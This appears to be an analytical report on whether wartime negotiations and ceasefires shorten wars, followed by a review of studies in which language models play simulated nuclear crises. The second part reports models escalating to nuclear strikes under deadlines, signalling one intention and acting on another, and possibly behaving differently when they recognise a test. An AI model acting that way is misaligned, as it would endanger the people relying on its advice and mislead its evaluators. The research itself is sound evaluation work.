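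## When talks and ceasefires shorten wars and when they prolong them

Even when two governments would both gain from a deal, an offer to talk can have very different effects. It may bring a settlement within weeks, or it may make one side look weak or give the other time to bring up fresh troops. An aid that recommends talks or a truce relies on a forecast of which will happen. Past wars are the main evidence for such forecasts, and people often quote that evidence carelessly.

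### How many wars end in an agreement

Two-thirds of the wars between states in the past two centuries ended through a negotiated agreement, according to *Words of War* (Min, 2025), a study of talks between enemies who are still fighting. Not all of these agreements were compromises, because Min includes wars in which one side got nearly everything it wanted. The Falklands War of 1982, for instance, ended after a day of talks on the terms of the Argentine garrison's surrender. Min also counts only 49 periods of negotiation that ended a war, or 53% of the 92 wars in the study, so the two-thirds figure presumably rests on a looser definition.

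CSIS says that 60% of all wars end in "some form of compromise", using figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that tracks armed conflicts. Another CSIS article, *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?* by Jensen and Macias, gives 66% from the same source and counts anything from a stalemate to a peace agreement as compromise. It also reports that 40% of wars end with no formal agreement. The 60% may be the remainder, in which case it measures how many wars end with a formal agreement rather than how many end in compromise.

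The Uppsala data can also treat a war as over when it has only died down, because some conflicts leave the count after killing fewer than 25 people in battle that year. *How wars end* (Sweijs and Bertolini, HCSS, 2022), which notes this problem, reports that a fifth of the wars since 1945 had a decisive outcome, almost a third ended in a ceasefire, a sixth ended in a peace agreement, and about three in ten ended in none of these ways. Abroad Review's *How do wars end* counts 72 endings in 52 wars between states, because some wars stopped and started again. Of these endings, 33 came through diplomacy and the other 39 through victory or the fighting petering out.

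| Source | Wars covered | What counts as an agreement or compromise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min | 92 wars between states, 1823–2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths | Any negotiated agreement, including a loser's terms | About 67% |
| CSIS | "All wars" in the Uppsala data | "Some form of compromise" | 60% |
| Jensen and Macias | "All wars" in the Uppsala data | Stalemate, ceasefire or peace agreement | 66% |
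| Abroad Review | 72 endings of wars between states, 1946–2023 | Diplomacy | 46% |
| Sweijs and Bertolini | Wars since 1945 | Peace agreement | About 17% |

An aid could quote any of these numbers accurately, but its choice of number could give a minister quite different hopes. How long the war has already lasted matters too. CSIS's *How Does It End?* reports that 26% of wars between states since 1946 ended within thirty days and another 25% within a year. About half of those wars were therefore of a different kind from one that a minister is still fighting in its second year.

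### Two centuries of talks, day by day

Min used more than 350 sources, including diplomatic papers, newspapers and histories, to classify each of the 36,834 days in the 92 wars by whether negotiations were under way. A day counted if official representatives were exchanging or weighing offers to end the fighting, directly or through a mediator, whether or not they were sincere. A short break did not end a period of talks if the two sides had agreed when to meet again. Min identified 189 periods of negotiation, which had a median length of nine days and took up 17% of the days at war. About a quarter of these periods ended the war.

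Min also scored 1,708 battles, with +1 for each victory by the side that started the war and −1 for each victory by its target. The sum of the scores over the previous sixty days shows which side has been winning. The method is crude, since a small clash counts as much as Stalingrad, the two world wars supply 47% of the battles, and Vietnam supplies only fifty in a dozen years. The record of talks may also have gaps. The latest secret negotiation in the data dates from 1965, and governments have probably held later ones that remain classified.

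Min's argument depends on a distinction between sincere and insincere talks. Min calls talks sincere when both sides are trying in good faith to reach an agreement, and insincere when at least one side is using them for something else, usually to shift the blame for the war or to gain time to regroup. Statistics cannot show what people intended. Min said at a UCLA Burkle Center event in 2025 that the quantitative work assumes talks were sincere if they ended the war, and more likely insincere if they did not. Citing those numbers as proof that talks fail because they are insincere would therefore be circular.

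A better test is who wanted the talks, which historians can observe before the outcome. Min found that talks sought by the warring governments themselves ended the war in 38 of 113 cases, or 34%. When outsiders had pressed for the talks, the war ended in 11 of 76 cases, or 14.5%.

### Portsmouth and Panmunjom

Russia and Japan negotiated only once during their war of 1904–05. Japan had won battle after battle, but Tsar Nicholas II still hoped for victory. At Mukden, in February and March 1905, the two armies suffered over 150,000 casualties, and Japan took control of southern Manchuria. Japan then quietly asked President Theodore Roosevelt to mediate, and Nicholas accepted in June, after another disastrous defeat, this time at sea. The talks ran from 9 to 30 August in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Japan dropped its demand for an indemnity and gained southern Manchuria, Korea and half of Sakhalin.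 According to Min, 95% of the war had passed before the talks began.

The talks were quick because the battles had left little to argue about, which could be read as a case for letting the fighting settle matters first. But those battles included Mukden, with its heavy casualties, and an adviser who had convinced Nicholas in January that Russia was losing might have got him similar terms without it.

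In the Korean War, the two sides began talks after one year and kept fighting for two more. They had hesitated because an offer to talk can look like a sign of weakness. Min cites a December 1950 memorandum, written while American forces were retreating, in which George Kennan and Dean Acheson warned that the Communist governments would take any approach as a request for peace on whatever terms were available. Talks became possible in June 1951, when a Soviet diplomat suggested an armistice in a radio broadcast, which let each side present the idea as someone else's.

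The talks opened at Kaesong on 10 July. Both sides had agreed to keep fighting, but the front went quiet for several weeks while they rested and rearmed. In August the Communist delegation walked out, and the United Nations Command, the American-led force defending South Korea, attacked until the talks resumed at Panmunjom in October. In November the UN side offered to accept the current front as the armistice line if the two sides agreed on everything else within thirty days. The Communists used the month to dig in, as some American officials had feared. The following February they proposed the Soviet Union as a neutral supervisor of the armistice, although Soviet pilots were secretly fighting in the war.

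The Americans were stalling too. Late in 1951 General Omar Bradley and the diplomat Charles Bohlen concluded that the war was going well enough that there was no hurry, but that the talks should continue, largely to satisfy America's allies. Almost half of the fifty deadliest days for the UN side came after negotiations began, as did half of China's casualties.

Min used the transcripts to test whether the fighting affected how seriously the delegates talked. Min classified 800 passages by hand as sincere or insincere, then trained a program to classify all 13,526 statements made at the talks. It labelled 39% insincere. A statement by the UN delegation in a full session had a 38% chance of being labelled sincere when the front had been still and casualties low, and a 70% chance when both movement and casualties were at their highest. The program was detecting hostile or stubborn language,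 which is only a rough guide to intentions, so a polite proposal that nobody could accept, such as the Soviet nomination, could pass as sincere.

The Korean case does not establish that talking prolonged the war. By the summer of 1951 neither side expected to win outright, and by May 1952 only the dispute over prisoners was left. Without talks, the armies might have kept fighting over the same hills without getting closer to an agreement. The case shows more clearly that peace can be far off when talks begin. An adviser who predicted peace by Christmas when the talks opened in July 1951 would have been wrong by more than a year and a half.

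### Why talks predict peace less well since 1945

Enemies negotiated on 11% of the days in wars before 1945 and on 28% of the days in later wars. A statistical test for abrupt changes in the frequency of talks supports Min's choice of 1945 as the dividing line. It also identified a change in 1972, when talks became rarer again.

Min attributes the change to pressure from outside. The United Nations and other bodies created after 1945 gave third parties more ways to push governments to negotiate. This pressure made talking less embarrassing, since a government could say it was only obliging the international community, but it also made talking with no intention of settling easier. Outsiders prompted 23% of talks before 1945 and 67% afterwards. They also found small countries easier to push, prompting 59% of talks when no major power was fighting and 20% when at least one was.

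Before 1945, each additional net victory for either side in the previous sixty days raised the chance that talks would begin by about 15%. After 1945, the link is too weak to distinguish from chance. A clear battlefield trend still helped talks succeed in both periods. Each net victory raised the chance of a settlement by 27% before 1945 and by more than 120% afterwards, although the later estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could plausibly be as low as 18%. This fits the bargaining model, in which the two sides learn from battles what to expect. It fits less well with the common advice to wait for a stalemate that hurts both sides, because Min found that clear trends predicted talks better than stalemates did.

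The cause of the change is less certain than its date. *Talking While Fighting* (Min 2020), an earlier article, put more weight on nuclear weapons and alliances. Internal and external talks can also be hard to tell apart. Min codes all three rounds in Korea as internal because no outsider led them, but the detailed history of the war stresses pressure from the UN and India. Under Min's coding, Korea counts as two failures and one success for talks that enemies sought themselves.

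Outsiders may also do worse because they take on harder wars. Min tested this with a separate record of 151 attempts at diplomatic intervention since 1945. Half came in the first third of a war, before anyone could know that it would be intractable. None of those stopped the fighting, but that is true by construction, because the thirds are measured against the war's eventual length and an attempt that ended the war would have fallen in its final days. Min's other evidence is stronger. If outsiders sought out hopeless cases, one would expect them to step in more often when the stakes were higher or more countries were involved, but they were no more likely to do so.

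Even on a day with external talks, which outsiders arranged, the war was about 2.8 times as likely to end as on a day with no talks, and on a day with internal talks it was 11.8 times as likely. Some of this association must arise because governments that have already decided to stop fighting hold talks to arrange it.

### After talks fail

Peace talks that fail may still affect the fighting, although people often defend talks by saying that it can't hurt to try. Min compared the sixty days before each failed round with the sixty days after it. The balance of recent battles moved an average of about a quarter of a battle toward the country that had been attacked. The shift was much larger after the first failed round than after later ones. Min found no such shift when he repeated the comparison with imaginary talks placed at random dates, so the passage of time alone is unlikely to explain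 it.

The likely reason is that the attacker is ready when the war starts and its target is not. A pause gives the target time to call up reserves and bring in weapons. Min argues that Israel survived the war of 1948–49 largely because its government used UN-sponsored talks and truces to do this. Talks also gave Britain time in 1982, when its ships sailed toward the Falklands while the American secretary of state shuttled between London and Buenos Aires.

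Some of the evidence fits this explanation poorly. Battles were 43% less frequent during talks that the enemies had sought themselves, but only 6% less frequent during talks that outsiders had pressed on them. If insincere talks help mainly by quieting the front, and outside pressure produces most of the insincere talks, one would expect the larger drop during talks that outsiders had pressed for.

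Min also said at the UCLA Burkle Center event that wars with failed talks last longer than they would have without them. That claim is harder to support, because a long war leaves more time for talks to fail. A longer war is also not always a worse result, since talks that bring a pause can prolong a war by saving the victim from conquest. Failed talks can also help civilians. Russia and Ukraine came nowhere near peace in early 2022, but they did agree on corridors through which, Min notes, about 125,000 people escaped in the first two weeks of the war. Russian forces faced repeated accusations of attacking civilians in those corridors.

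### What makes a ceasefire last

Talks and ceasefires usually happened separately in Min's data, where 9% of negotiations included a ceasefire and 30% of ceasefires included negotiations. The value of a ceasefire depends heavily on how long it holds.

Virginia Page Fortna's *Peace Time* (2004) follows 48 ceasefires in wars between states from the late 1940s to the late 1990s. It estimates the risk that each would break down in a given year, allowing for other influences on peace, such as a decisive victory, a shared border or a history of conflict. Peace lasted longer when the agreement created a demilitarised zone, brought in peacekeepers, set up a joint commission to handle disputes or included an explicit guarantee from an outside power. These measures address the commitment problem. A demilitarised zone makes a surprise attack harder, monitors can tell a stray patrol from an invasion,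 and a guarantor gives an attacker more to lose.

Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen challenged this in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005). They found that ceasefires were more likely to collapse when outsiders had imposed them, and more likely to last when the battles had consistently favoured one side. They found less evidence that strong agreements keep the peace. Min lists both works among those linking clear battlefield results to a more durable peace, so the disagreement is mainly about how much strong agreements can help peace last.

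Whether ceasefires shorten wars is hard to establish because nobody assigns ceasefires, or their terms, at random. Enemies who already mean to keep the peace may accept monitors more readily, which would make monitors look more useful than they are. If monitors instead go where the danger is greatest, they would look less useful than they are. Suppose all dangerous truces get monitors and 45% of them collapse, but 60% would have collapsed without monitors. Easy truces get no monitors, and 20% of them collapse. A simple comparison would show a 45% failure rate with monitors and 20% without, and a decision aid trained on those figures might advise against monitors even though they prevent a quarter of the collapses among dangerous truces.

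Fortna's later book on civil wars, *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), found that peacekeepers tended to go to the harder cases, and that peace lasted longer where they went. But statistical controls can only adjust for differences that researchers have measured, and nobody has a good measure of whether two governments privately intend to fight again.

### Whether victory brings a better peace

In *Give War a Chance* (1999), the strategist Edward Luttwak argued that outsiders should often let wars run their course. In his view, war resolves political conflicts and leads to peace only when it exhausts both sides or one of them wins, and a ceasefire interrupts that process and lets both rearm.

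The best-known statistical support comes from Monica Duffy Toft's *Ending Civil Wars* (2010), which compared the endings of civil wars since 1940 and found that war returned about twice as often after negotiated settlements as after victories. Victories by rebels were the most stable. Sweijs and Bertolini report that four in ten of the peace agreements negotiated between 1975 and 2018 broke down.

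Roy Licklider's earlier study of 91 civil wars, *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars* (1995), found that victories were more stable than settlements only in wars over ethnic or religious identity. In those wars, mass killing of the losers was also more likely after a victory. If success is measured by whether wars restart, a peace that lasts because one side can no longer resist counts as a success.

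In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied 38 negotiated settlements of civil wars and found that peace was more likely to last when the agreement shared out more kinds of power, including control of the army and territory as well as seats in government. Toft similarly concluded that negotiators should pay more attention to reforming the armed forces and to punishing whoever breaks the deal.

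A more basic problem with using these comparisons as advice is that a government can choose to keep fighting but can't choose to win. Suppose war returns after 24% of settlements and 12% of victories, and that fighting on has a 40% chance of victory and otherwise leads to the same settlement later. The risk of another war after fighting on is then 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 24% = 19.2%. Fighting on therefore reduces the risk by less than five percentage points while prolonging the current war, and this calculation leaves out the possibility that the government loses.

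Min rejects both Luttwak's position and the view that talking can never hurt. The median war between 1900 and 1945 lasted 220 days and killed 26,700 people, while the median since then has lasted 157 days and killed 6,000. This counts against the idea that outside diplomacy generally makes wars worse, although so much else changed after 1945 that diplomacy may explain little of the decline. Min thinks outsiders should press hardest once one side has a clear advantage, and should be very cautious about adding a ceasefire to talks before then. *Negotiation as a tool of war* (McInerny, 2025) reports a further suggestion, that mediators should keep revising their proposals as the fighting changes.

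### Talking, stopping and holding out for better terms

An aid biased toward ending a war could therefore favour talks, a stop to the fighting, or terms that are likely to hold, and these aims can lead to opposite recommendations. In the autumn of 1951, an aid that favoured talks would have recommended only that the delegates at Panmunjom keep meeting, even as thousands died. One that favoured stopping the fighting would have recommended an immediate ceasefire at the front. One that favoured durable terms might have allowed some further fighting to secure a demilitarised zone and an American promise to defend South Korea.

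The bias weight λ does not determine which of these an aid will recommend. Suppose a minister can have a bare ceasefire today, with a 40% chance of collapsing into a new war that would do 60 units of harm. Two more months of fighting would do 10 units of harm but secure a ceasefire with monitors and a guarantor, which would have a 20% chance of collapse. The terms are otherwise the same. The expected harm is 0.4 × 60 = 24 for the bare ceasefire and 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 for the stronger one, so an unbiased aid narrowly recommends waiting.

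If λ is 0.5 and the aid applies the extra weight only to the present war, the two months count as 15 and the total for waiting is 15 + 12 = 27. The aid therefore recommends the bare ceasefire, which has a lower total of 24. If it applies the same weight to the next war as well, the total is 36 for the bare ceasefire and 33 for waiting, so it recommends waiting. Whoever sets the weight has to decide whether "further fighting" includes a war that has not started yet. The aid then needs an estimate of how likely that war is, and the evidence for that estimate is the weakest.

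## How language models behave in simulated wars and crises

A model's specifications don't show how it leans on questions of war, so researchers put models into invented crises and record what they choose. Since 2024 they have mostly found that models are quick to escalate, and many commentators have concluded that an AI adviser would make wars worse. The 2026 experiments support the narrower conclusion that the same model's play can range from timid to ruthless, depending on its goals and the rules of the game. The best-known game also gave players no way to end a war by agreement.

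### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for much of the later work. In each game, one model controlled all eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model then described the consequences. The paper tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Some games started after an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. All five models escalated in some games, in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even from the neutral start. The nations tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons.

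Those games had no human players, so they could not show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave one wargame to 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the game, Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near Taiwan, and the players recommend a response to the president. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 8. The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first of the game's two moves, but showed no clear pattern in the second. They were also poor stand-ins for particular kinds of people, since their answers hardly changed when the researchers told them to simulate teams of pacifists or of aggressive sociopaths.

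A year later the Washington think tank CSIS asked models for recommendations in foreign policy crises, using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions that every model answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by CSIS and the company Scale AI, reports that those models differed widely and that their advice depended on which country they were advising.

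### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, reported a tournament between three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games.

In every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the enemy's next move. It then chose a signal, which announced its intentions, and an action, which could be quite different. Both sides moved at the same time and chose from 30 options. Payne gave each option a score that the models did not see. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to the pre-crisis positions 0, a full-scale conventional assault 80, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities 1,000.

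Comparing the models' signals with their actions showed how they used their reputations. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but when it chose an action between 200 and 500, 70% of the time it went further than it had signalled. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, at 75%, and when it departed from a signal, it usually did less than it had threatened.

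Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, but won six of its eight games with deadlines. Its average action score rose from 78 to 200, while the averages of Claude and Gemini barely changed. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes as the deadline approached. Payne's rules include random accidents that push some nuclear-level actions further up the scale, and one such accident turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

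Luck is an unlikely explanation for the reversal. If we shuffled GPT-5.2's six wins at random among those twelve games, all four open-ended games would end up without a win only about 3% of the time. The effect of the deadlines is harder to separate from that of the stories that came with them. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the model was also told in its prompt that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack or was plotting to overthrow its government. Payne acknowledges this problem, but also mentions earlier rounds, before the rules enforced the deadlines, in which GPT-5.2 held back even when told that it had to strike first to survive. This suggests that the deadline itself caused the reversal, though Payne gives no figures for those rounds.

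The late escalation may have been a sensible response to the rules. With a deadline, losing by a little is as bad as losing everything. Suppose a player who is slightly behind has a 5% chance of recovering by conventional means and a 40% chance with a nuclear strike. If the player cares only about winning, the strike is the better move, however many people it would kill. Goemans's losing leader gambles for the same reason. An aid that followed such a player's priorities would also recommend the strike, so GPT-5.2's choice does not show that the model puts a low value on peace. But it does show that training the model to avoid harm did not stop it from choosing a terribly harmful action when its goal seemed to require one.

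### What the 95% counts

The most quoted result of the tournament is that 95% of the games went nuclear. Payne reports two figures of 95%, each of which must mean 20 of the 21 games. The first counts games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert or threatening to use them. The second counts games in which at least one side reached or exceeded the score for a tactical nuclear strike.

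Readers have mixed up these figures. A press release from King's College London, Payne's university, gives 95% for mutual signalling and calls tactical use "less common". "Less common" is right for each model taken separately, since Claude reached 450 in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), otherwise a careful critique, gives 95% for signalling by at least one side, but that happened in every game. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* describes nuclear escalation as "unavoidable" in nearly every scenario. But when GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

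The count of tactical use may be too high. It includes every action scored at 450 or more, but two of those actions, scored at 850 and 950, are threats against the enemy's homeland that involve no strike. Payne notes three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The counts also include accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games and could turn a nuclear threat, scored at 350, into a strike.

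Payne's figures for how often opponents backed down also differ. His blog post *Shall we play a game?* says they did so 25% of the time after a tactical nuclear strike. In the paper, 25% is the rate after all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. For strikes and anything above them, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. All these figures support the claim that nuclear escalation rarely made the other model retreat, but 21 games are too few to establish the rate precisely.

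### A game with no way to make peace

Eight of the 30 options scored below zero, and the models chose none of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action they took was returning to the pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving in.

Most of the eight options that Payne calls de-escalatory are forms of accommodation. Six are withdrawals of increasing size, ending in surrender. Another is to make symbolic gestures of restraint, and the last is to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire, which need not concede anything on the issues in dispute. So the models also never chose to propose a ceasefire.

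The rules gave them little reason to do otherwise. Each turn, the side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the scores. If the enemy launched a full-scale assault (80), a player who answered with border raids (50) faced a gap of 30 points, while one who proposed a ceasefire (−15) faced a gap of 95. The enemy also had no way to accept the proposal. A game could end only when one side gained enough territory for a knockout, one side surrendered, both chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, or time ran out. In terms of the bargaining model, there may have been many divisions of the territory that both sides would have preferred to nuclear war, but the players had no way to agree to any of them.

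The scenarios pushed the same way. In one, Payne warned that allies would defect if the leader backed down, and in another that weakness would speed up the country's decline. In the prompt for a contest over mineral deposits, he stated that there was no partial victory and the winner would take everything, though Fearon argues that few real prizes are truly indivisible.

It is still surprising that no losing player tried proposing a ceasefire. The models did not see the scores, and a real government in that position might well have made an offer to find out how the enemy would respond. But the result is weak evidence about what models would recommend when a truce is available. Other researchers' experiments, in which models can make and accept peace offers, are a better test.

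Payne's results show that a model can limit the fighting without ending the war. The game between two copies of GPT-5.2 was the least violent in the tournament, but it ran for the full 40 turns while one side slowly lost ground. The game between two copies of Claude ended in seven turns, after one threatened to destroy the other's cities. The scenarios differed and the rules rewarded escalation, so these results do not mean that such threats would end real wars sooner. But someone who picked GPT-5.2 as an adviser because it seemed peaceful would have chosen a model that kept the violence down and took no steps to end the war.

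### Eight models and 380,000 answers

Jensen and colleagues tested models on separate prompts rather than in an interactive game, which allowed a much larger sample. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control, building nuclear weapons, and stopping other countries from building them. The researchers then varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

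In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The two nuclear courses together made up 8% of ERNIE's answers, the lowest share of any model, and 23% of GLM's, the highest. Both models are Chinese, so country of origin does not explain the difference. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

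Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached the tactical nuclear threshold in every one of Payne's deadline games, yet it almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. Telling it that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised its share of nuclear answers by only 4.2 percentage points. The difference in setup may explain the gap. Each benchmark question covers a single moment, whereas by the end of a deadline game the model had been losing for many turns to an opponent that was also escalating. A model's rate of nuclear use is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test.

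The answers were also unstable. All five runs of the same escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. This is a strict standard, because a model that gave its most common answer on 85% of runs would meet it only 44% of the time. Such a model would give the same answer in at least four of five runs 84% of the time, but the eight models did so on only 67% of prompts, so they must have been much less consistent than that on some questions. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear course in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who asked only once would not know that the model might switch between the two if asked again. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use more often than any other.

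The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, the share of nuclear answers, averaged over the eight models, was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this a bias. Pakistan's stated policy, for example, is to threaten early nuclear use against a conventional invasion, so a good adviser to Pakistan might mention nuclear use more often. Judging whether the models exaggerate such differences would require an independent view of what each country's advisers should recommend.

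The benchmark contains another hint that restraint and willingness to reach agreements are separate tendencies. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it refused to cooperate with arms control in 69%. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused arms control more often than five of the other seven. These refusals came partly from the format, which allowed only yes or no. When the researchers gave all eight models three of the arms control prompts again, with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

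In the escalation menu, "No escalation" likewise covers both carrying on at the present intensity and seeking a truce, so a high score for it does not show that a model favours ending the war. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their results do not show whether 8% or 23% is high compared with what experienced officials would have recommended in the same scenarios.

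### Why the models escalate

Panda and Reddie blame the training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to stop a nuclear war after it has started or how to live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in official statements how willing their leaders are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if the enemy believes the threats. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, which stay out of the training data. A model trained on this material would have learned from many more examples of making threats than of backing down.

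Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 wargame studies, has a similar suspicion. The Decoder quotes her as saying that AI seems to understand escalation but not de-escalation, and that "we don't really know why that is."

Two observations support this explanation. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese instead of English. The crisis was the same, so the difference probably came from what the models had learned in each language. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening in the game. The model appeared to be repeating history instead of assessing the situation.

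But League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, think the main cause may be the goals that researchers give the players. Their own games involved two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. At first the AI players set their own aims, and they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, expecting more trouble, but the players again backed down, this time without demonstrations. Finally they gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

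They ran each version only a few times, which they acknowledge cannot settle the question. If half of all such games ended in nuclear use regardless of the goals, three games in a row without it would still happen one time in eight.

Older research gives some support to the idea that models can escalate because of faults in their goals. Lamparth and colleagues note that the US military's early attempts to replace human players with computer models led to more nuclear use. Unlike language models, those programs had not learned from writing about deterrence. The researcher who studied them suspected that their goals left out the moral weight people attach to killing.

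Neither explanation can be complete. Payne's models were all trained on much the same strategic literature, as presumably were Jensen's, yet they behaved very differently. GPT-5.2 also changed its behaviour when it had a deadline, although its training was the same in every game. Goals cannot explain everything either, because models with the same goals behaved differently. In Payne's scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stopped at nuclear signalling.

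Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint may have come from human feedback that trained it to avoid violent answers, strongly enough to hold in most situations but not when the alternative was certain defeat. Even then, the model tried to spare population centres, and both times it reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had escalated its lower choice. Only OpenAI could check this explanation, since outsiders do not know how the company trained the model. The explanation is compatible with the other two. A model could learn its moves from training text, human feedback could discourage the violent ones, and the goal could determine when that discouragement fails.

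### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson's games differed from Payne's in two ways. Their players mostly set their own goals, and they could describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. Either difference could explain the calmer results. League and Dawson therefore propose taking a single version of one model and a single scenario, and running a few hundred games that vary only these two features. The possible explanations predict different results:

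| Main cause of escalation | Own goals, free moves | Own goals, menu | Given goal, free moves | Given goal, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | High | High | High | High |
| The goal | Low | Low | High | High |
| The menu | Low | High | Low | High |

The evidence so far best fits the middle row. League and Dawson found little escalation with free moves until they gave Red a goal. Payne found a great deal of escalation with a menu and scenarios that demanded victory. The missing combination is a menu without an assigned goal. The benchmark comes closest, since it has no winner, and it produced almost no nuclear use. These studies differ in many other ways, so they only suggest what a proper experiment would find.

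That experiment would not test Panda and Reddie's explanation, because a single model has the same training text in all four versions of the game. Researchers could test it by training one copy of a model further on histories of armistices, negotiated defeats and crises that leaders defused, and a second copy on the same amount of text about unrelated subjects. If the first copy escalated less than the second in all four versions, the training text would be part of the cause. Researchers could test Payne's suggestion similarly, by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning on human feedback.

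To test whether models are biased against ending wars, the experiment should also let a player in half of the games propose terms that end the war if the other side accepts them. If models given a goal of victory kept fighting when good terms were available, that would be much stronger evidence of such a bias than eight unused options in a game where concessions brought no benefit.

### From simulated leaders to advisers

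For a language model, playing a president is a different task from advising one. Payne's prompts described each leader's character. Premier Beta, for example, is unpredictable, ambitious and fond of dramatic gestures, with a high tolerance for risk. When Gemini played this role, the reason it gave for one nuclear demonstration was that its reputation rested on refusing to be intimidated. A good portrayal of a reckless leader will include reckless decisions, and the same model might have advised against them if the prompt had made it the premier's chief of staff. The role does not explain everything, though, because Payne found that each model kept its own style whichever country it led.

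The benchmark is closer to advising, since it asks the model to recommend a course of action to a government. But real advisers can ask for more information, combine options or attach conditions, and the person they advise can refuse. Nobody has yet shown how much these models would change the decisions of experienced officials. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that so readily suggest nuclear threats could gradually make such threats seem normal.

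The models' forecasts in Payne's study may be better evidence about advisers than their moves are, because predicting the enemy is part of an adviser's job. On average, the enemy's actions scored 43 points higher than GPT-5.2 had predicted and 55 points lower than Gemini had predicted. Claude was off by only 6 points on average, although its individual forecasts missed by 85. Such errors can sway a decision about a truce even if the aid's values stay the same, because overestimating the enemy's aggression makes a ceasefire look more dangerous than it is, while underestimating that aggression makes it look too safe.

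When an accident made a model's action go further than it had chosen, the model was told and could have explained this to the enemy, but none ever did. When the enemy had an accident, the models treated it as evidence of aggression or unreliability. In a real war, an aid that treated every stray missile as deliberate would add to the kind of distrust that kept Brazil from negotiating with Paraguay's López.

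Panda and Reddie object that games between models show nothing about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a strong objection to using these games to predict wars. It matters less for judging a decision aid, because there we want to learn how the model behaves, but the games still leave out the people who would work with the aid.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, sensibly argues that wargames can expose failures in a model that will influence decisions, but that a good result does not show that the model is safe to use. Matlin wants a separate safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check, before any wargame that uses language models informs planning or policy. Matlin also warns about open-ended games in which a model both plays the sides and decides what happens, as in the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. If such a game ends in disaster, the cause may be the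 players' choices or the consequences the model wrote for them. Payne avoided this problem by using fixed rules to calculate the results.

Even a well-built game tests a model under only one set of conditions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that prompts can reduce escalation. A model may also answer differently if it recognises a test. An evaluator who had seen only GPT-5.2's open-ended games would have reported that it avoided escalation even when that meant losing, and would not have known that it behaved differently when time was running out.

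## How well language models negotiate peace

Unlike Payne, other researchers have let models make and answer offers of peace, or have given them a different part in the talks.

A foreign ministry might want a language model to seek the best terms for its own side, to mediate by helping both sides find terms that each will accept, or to draft an agreement. Researchers have tested models on all three tasks, but rarely in situations close to a real war.

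### Bargaining when a win is worth three draws

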